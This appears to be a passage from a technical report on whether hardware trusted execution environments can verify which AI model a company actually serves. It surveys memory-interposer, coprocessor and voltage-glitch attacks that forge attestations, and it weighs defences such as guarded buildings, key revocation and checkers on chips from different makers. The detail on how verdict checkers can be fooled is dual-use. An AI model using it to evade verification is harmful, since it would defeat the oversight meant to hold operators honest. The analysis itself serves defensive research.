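DDRop makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor treats it as current. If the checker writes "fail" over a "pass" left from the previous request and that write is discarded, the checker may read back "pass". DDRop was not demonstrated on a checker of this kind, but it caused the same loss of freshness in security-critical data.

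On TDX, the attackers used lost writes to gain control over the tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses. They could then start a virtual machine containing any software and overwrite its measurement with that of a trusted one, and TDX signed the false measurement. This worked even in the optional mode that stores an integrity code with each line of memory. In the standard mode, they could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory, with a 50% chance of success on each try.

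The table shows what researchers demonstrated with each attack. SGX here means the current server version.

| Attack | Cost | Memory | Reads secrets | Alters memory | Forges attestations for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | Yes | Yes | SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under $50 | DDR4 | Yes | Yes | SEV-SNP |
| WireTap, 2025 | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Yes | No | SGX |
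| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Yes | No | SGX and TDX |
| DDRop, 2026 | $159 | DDR5 | Yes, on TDX in standard mode | Yes | TDX |

The table may understate the effect of Battering RAM, since Intel says attackers could use it, like WireTap, against SGX attestation keys. DDRop's effect on SGX is less clear. De Meulemeester and colleagues list server SGX among the designs that lack freshness, but the forged reports they describe are for TDX.

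These prices exclude the researchers' time and skill, which cost far more than the parts. But the DDRop team has published its designs, so a later attacker would need less of both. The cost of the hardware would not deter a company that saves thousands of dollars a month by running a smaller model.

### Borrowing a GPU's attestation

When a company runs the whole model on a protected NVIDIA GPU, the customer checks one attestation from the CPU and another from the GPU. TEE.fail broke this check without attacking the GPU.

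Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation and presented it alongside a genuine one from a GPU in a different computer. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running their programs without any TEE protection. Their targets included a language-model hosting tool built on dstack, a development kit from Phala Network.

The GPU's signature can show that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but not which computer it is in. The customer relies on the protected software on the processor to check that, and if the processor's attestation is false, the check can't be trusted. The company in the example could then keep one protected GPU to supply attestations and run the smaller model on any number of ordinary GPUs.

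A small checker that treats the GPU as untrusted doesn't need the GPU's attestation, so the company would gain nothing by borrowing one. But a forged processor quote also defeats this kind of checker.

### Attacks on SEV-SNP without an added device

SEV-SNP relies on a security coprocessor, a small separate processor that AMD builds into the chip. The coprocessor sets up the protections when the server starts, measures each virtual machine and signs the attestation reports. In 2026, researchers repeatedly found ways for the operator's software to mislead this coprocessor or take it over.

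Shen and Qin's extraction of the root seed on EPYC Milan, mentioned in the previous section, had the most lasting effect. AMD derives a signing key for each firmware version by hashing the seed many times, with one fewer hash for each newer version. Suppose version 9 gets the seed hashed 246 times and version 10 gets it hashed 245 times. Version 10 can compute version 9's value by hashing its own once more, but version 9 can't reverse the hash to compute version 10's. Anyone who has the seed can derive the keys for every version.

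AMD told Shen and Qin that no action was necessary, because their attack starts by exploiting a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware released since 2021 prevents this first step. This firmware protects an owner who wants to keep intruders out, but an untrusted operator can install the older firmware and extract the seed anyway. The seed is fixed in the chip, so an update can't replace it.

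Other attacks interfere with the way the chip routes data between its parts:

| Attack | Processors tested | What the operator must control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Zen 5 | Hypervisor and startup firmware | Reads and alters protected memory, forges reports |
| Breakfast | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Turns on debug mode, forges reports |
| Mior | Zen 5 | Hypervisor, startup firmware and an attached device | Reads and alters protected memory, forges reports |

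*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) redirected the coprocessor's writes while the coprocessor was setting up the table that records who may use each page of memory. The coprocessor reported success, but the table kept the contents the hypervisor had put there. The attack could then replace a virtual machine's stored measurement, and this worked every time. Turning on debug mode took 1.97 tries on average over 1,006 experiments, and the average attack lasted 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine couldn't detect the failed tries.

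*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) used the coprocessor's high privileges to write to parts of the chip that the hypervisor couldn't change directly. The attacks took 1 to 25 milliseconds and always succeeded. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the coprocessor use memory contents that didn't match the main processor's caches, and gained full read and write access to a virtual machine that had passed attestation.

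Mior, whose details became public in November 2026, redirects the coprocessor's writes to an attached device, such as a graphics card, that can return the expected values when the coprocessor checks them. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, researchers copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine. Both tests worked with AMD's newest protection for encrypted memory turned on.

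*Mior* (2026) calls this a software-only attack, since the operator doesn't need to build or install special hardware. The attack does require a graphics card, but servers that run AI models usually have one. The researchers tested only a Zen 5 processor but consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

Two further attacks matter to a checker even though they don't forge reports. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) manipulates the pointer that a program uses to find its temporary data and return addresses, which can make the program jump to the wrong code. *Skyfall*, published in the same week as Mior's details, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine by reading data left in the processor's cache.

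AMD has responded to most of these attacks with updates. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* covers the flaw behind Fabricked and rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10. For Mior, AMD dated the coprocessor firmware August 12 and planned to send server makers the complete package in December, according to The Hacker News. Once the updates are available, customers can reject reports from older versions, which should work against these attacks but not the one on Milan's seed. However, Mior worked on firmware that already contained the fix for Fabricked, so a current version number is evidence only that known flaws have been fixed.

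### What the AMD attacks mean for SGX

None of these attacks works on SGX as it stands, because they exploit AMD's coprocessor, its internal data routes or details of its processor cores. A stolen AMD seed also can't sign an SGX quote, because SGX quotes depend on Intel's keys. A customer who accepts only SGX quotes can therefore ignore a forged SEV-SNP report, but one who accepts either kind is exposed to flaws in both.

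The attacks on AMD processors aren't evidence that Intel's SGX is free of similar flaws. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test Intel's processors too, but Intel's method for checking the chip's configuration is closed and undocumented, whereas AMD had published enough code for them to work out what was happening. They note that a Google review of Intel's TDX considered malicious startup firmware and found no weakness, but that the reviewers also complained about missing specifications and source code. The difference in the number of published attacks may be partly due to how easily outsiders can examine each company's processors.

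### Voltage faults

If a processor's supply voltage drops too low at the wrong moment, the processor may skip an instruction or produce a wrong number. An attacker who can time such a fault can change a program's behaviour without changing its code.

In 2019, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues showed in *Plundervolt* that an operator could use software to cause errors in an SGX enclave's multiplications, by lowering the voltage on Intel processors that let the operating system adjust it. They recovered secret keys from faulty encryption results. Intel's updates let server and PC makers lock the voltage setting, and the attestation shows whether it is locked.

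An operator with physical access can bypass the lock. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a device costing about $30 that sends commands directly to the processor's voltage regulator on the motherboard. Both attacks targeted desktop processors, so they don't show how easily an operator could attack a current Xeon.

Shen and Qin describe earlier work in which Buhren and colleagues used voltage faults to make AMD's coprocessor accept unsigned firmware, and extracted signing secrets from Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors.

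Random errors in a checker's arithmetic would seldom help the company. If a fault changes one side of the test y·s = x·(Ws), the two sides will almost always differ and the checker will reject the result. The final comparison is a better target, because a fault that skips it could make the checker accept any result. The signing step is also a good target, because with a common way of computing RSA signatures, one faulty signature can be enough to reveal the key. The checker should therefore verify each signature before releasing it.

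Microcontrollers are easier to attack because they are simple and their power connections are accessible. On a chip with TrustZone-M, the division between the Secure World and the Normal World depends partly on settings that secure software writes at startup. A well-timed drop in voltage, called a glitch, can make the chip skip one of those writes and leave memory that should be protected open to the Normal World.

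In the factory camera, a glitch might skip the comparison that rejects an altered program. VECODI's secure code would then sign whatever that program produced. The manager owns the camera and could practise on another of the same model.

A common defence is to repeat important comparisons and settings, so that one glitch isn't enough. If a glitch skips a comparison once in 1,000 tries, skipping two by chance would take a million tries on average. But Sass, Mitev and Sadeghi showed in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (2023) that an attacker can search for the right timings much more efficiently. They tested four chips with TrustZone-M, two of which had built-in defences against faults, and achieved four faults in a row after about a day on average. Repetition therefore slows an attack but can't protect a device that the attacker can keep for a week.

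### Who trusts the owner of the building

Intel treats physical attacks such as WireTap and Battering RAM as out of scope and doesn't plan to list either in the public database of vulnerabilities. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

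This position is defensible. Most customers of a large cloud company worry about hackers, other customers and the occasional dishonest employee. The cloud company guards its buildings, and a physical attack on one customer would put its whole business at risk. Protecting terabytes of memory against interposers would somewhat reduce speed or capacity for every customer.

Asad and colleagues point out that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and owns the hardware, but SEV-SNP's threat model treats it as untrusted as the hypervisor operator and trusted as the physical host. They argue that TEE.fail and similar attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

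This division makes no sense when the purpose is to inspect the operator. A company that would edit a program to pass off a cheaper model has the same reason to install a $159 device. An inspector can't define physical attacks as out of scope, because the operator controls access to the building. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in existing products, many of which use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that the attacker could also be a technician, someone in the supply chain or a government that compels access.

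Vendors also apply this boundary less strictly than their statements suggest. AMD added its startup search after BadRAM. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and calls it outside the threat model, but AMD released updates anyway. Vendors seem willing to block physical attacks when firmware can do it easily. Interposers are harder to block. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how its current processors encrypt memory.

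### Guarded premises and tamper evidence

If the hardware can't resist attacks by its owner, someone else can guard it. Chuang and colleagues report that several TEE services have started verifying that servers are in secure cloud buildings, and that some plan to accept only processors on an approved list. Intel likewise suggests that owners identify the certificates of the platforms they control. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes endorsement by an organisation as a defence against physical attacks, and aims to make it work across different TEEs.

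For the customer in the example, someone other than the company must own the building. A neutral data centre could hold the whole server, but it may be more practical to move only part of the work. An enclave that checks every matrix product needs a fast connection to the GPU, but a server that re-runs a random sample of answers needs only the records, so it can sit in a guarded room elsewhere. The company would have to trust the room's operator with its weights.

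An attestation doesn't prove where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar on protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of combining them, and none stopped an attacker from showing the customer a genuine server's attestation while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. This mainly threatens the secrecy of private questions. A checker that signs its verdicts as described earlier is less exposed, because the compromised machine can't sign them without the key.

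Guards can't prevent forgery if the company extracted the attestation key before the server moved to the guarded building, because the company could keep forging quotes from its own office. Checking quotes against a list of approved processors wouldn't help, since the stolen key belongs to one of them. The organisation that runs the building should therefore buy the server itself, preferably not from the company or its usual supplier.

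Seals, cameras and sensors that detect an open case are cheaper than a guarded building, but they have to cover the memory slots, and somebody has to inspect them. DDRop is compact and runs at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory, which an alert customer might have noticed. A broken seal reveals the attack only at the next inspection, so the customer would have to discard every verdict since the previous one, which could be a month of verdicts if inspections are monthly.

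### Revoking stolen keys

Chip makers can publish lists of keys that customers should no longer accept. Revocation works better now than at the time of Foreshadow, when anonymous signatures hid which machine's key had leaked. The key that TEE.fail extracts belongs to one machine, so Intel could revoke it without affecting other machines.

But somebody has to notice the theft first. A company that attacks its own server won't report it, and a forged quote looks the same as a real one. The customer might become suspicious if one processor signed more verdicts in a day than it could have checked, but a careful operator would stay below that number.

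Revocation also can't repair a design flaw, because the company could replace the revoked processor, repeat the attack and get a new valid key. Forged reports from Milan processors can show any firmware version, so rejecting that generation entirely may be the only safe policy for a customer who doesn't trust the operator.

### Checkers on chips from different makers

A customer could require two verdicts, one from SGX and another from an AMD or ARM processor, so that the company would have to defeat both. This would protect against a flaw like Mior, which affects only AMD, and against a single manufacturer secretly helping the company.

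The benefit depends on whether the two designs fail independently. Suppose the company has a one-in-ten chance of defeating each checker. If the failures are independent, it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of defeating both. But if the same method works on both, the chance of defeating both stays close to one in ten.

TEE.fail, a memory-interposer attack, worked against both Intel's and AMD's processors because both encrypt memory deterministically and use the same kind of memory module. If the two checkers used chips from different makers, the company would therefore need only a second interposer, at trivial extra cost. Giving the checkers different owners would probably help more. If one of them is in a data centre chosen by the customer, the company doesn't have unlimited time to tamper with both.

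### Better-protected memory

The integrity tree in early SGX would defeat the main step in both Battering RAM and DDRop, and its changing counters would prevent the repeated ciphertexts that WireTap and TEE.fail rely on. Current Xeons don't have this tree. Old desktop processors do, but they are vulnerable to Plundervolt and Foreshadow and don't suit a modern GPU server.

Intel seems unlikely to restore the tree for SGX. It plans to end SGX after the Diamond Rapids processor family and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. A checker designed around SGX now will probably have to move to another TEE later.

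The remaining option is to keep everything, including the attestation key, on the chip, where an interposer can't reach it. On SGX, fitting the code and data in the processor's cache isn't enough, because the operator can force cached data out to the memory modules, as Chuang and colleagues did in their attack.

On-chip memory could hold the arithmetic check for one layer at a time, or a short list of rules for an agent. The company would then have to use glitching or attack the silicon, which takes more skill than fitting a device into a memory slot. Chips for bank cards and passports include sensors and duplicated circuits against these attacks, but they are slow and have little memory. Such a chip could probably protect the signing key and count failed checks while a faster processor ran the checks. The key would be safer, but the chip would still sign a false verdict if the company had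 altered the faster processor's memory.
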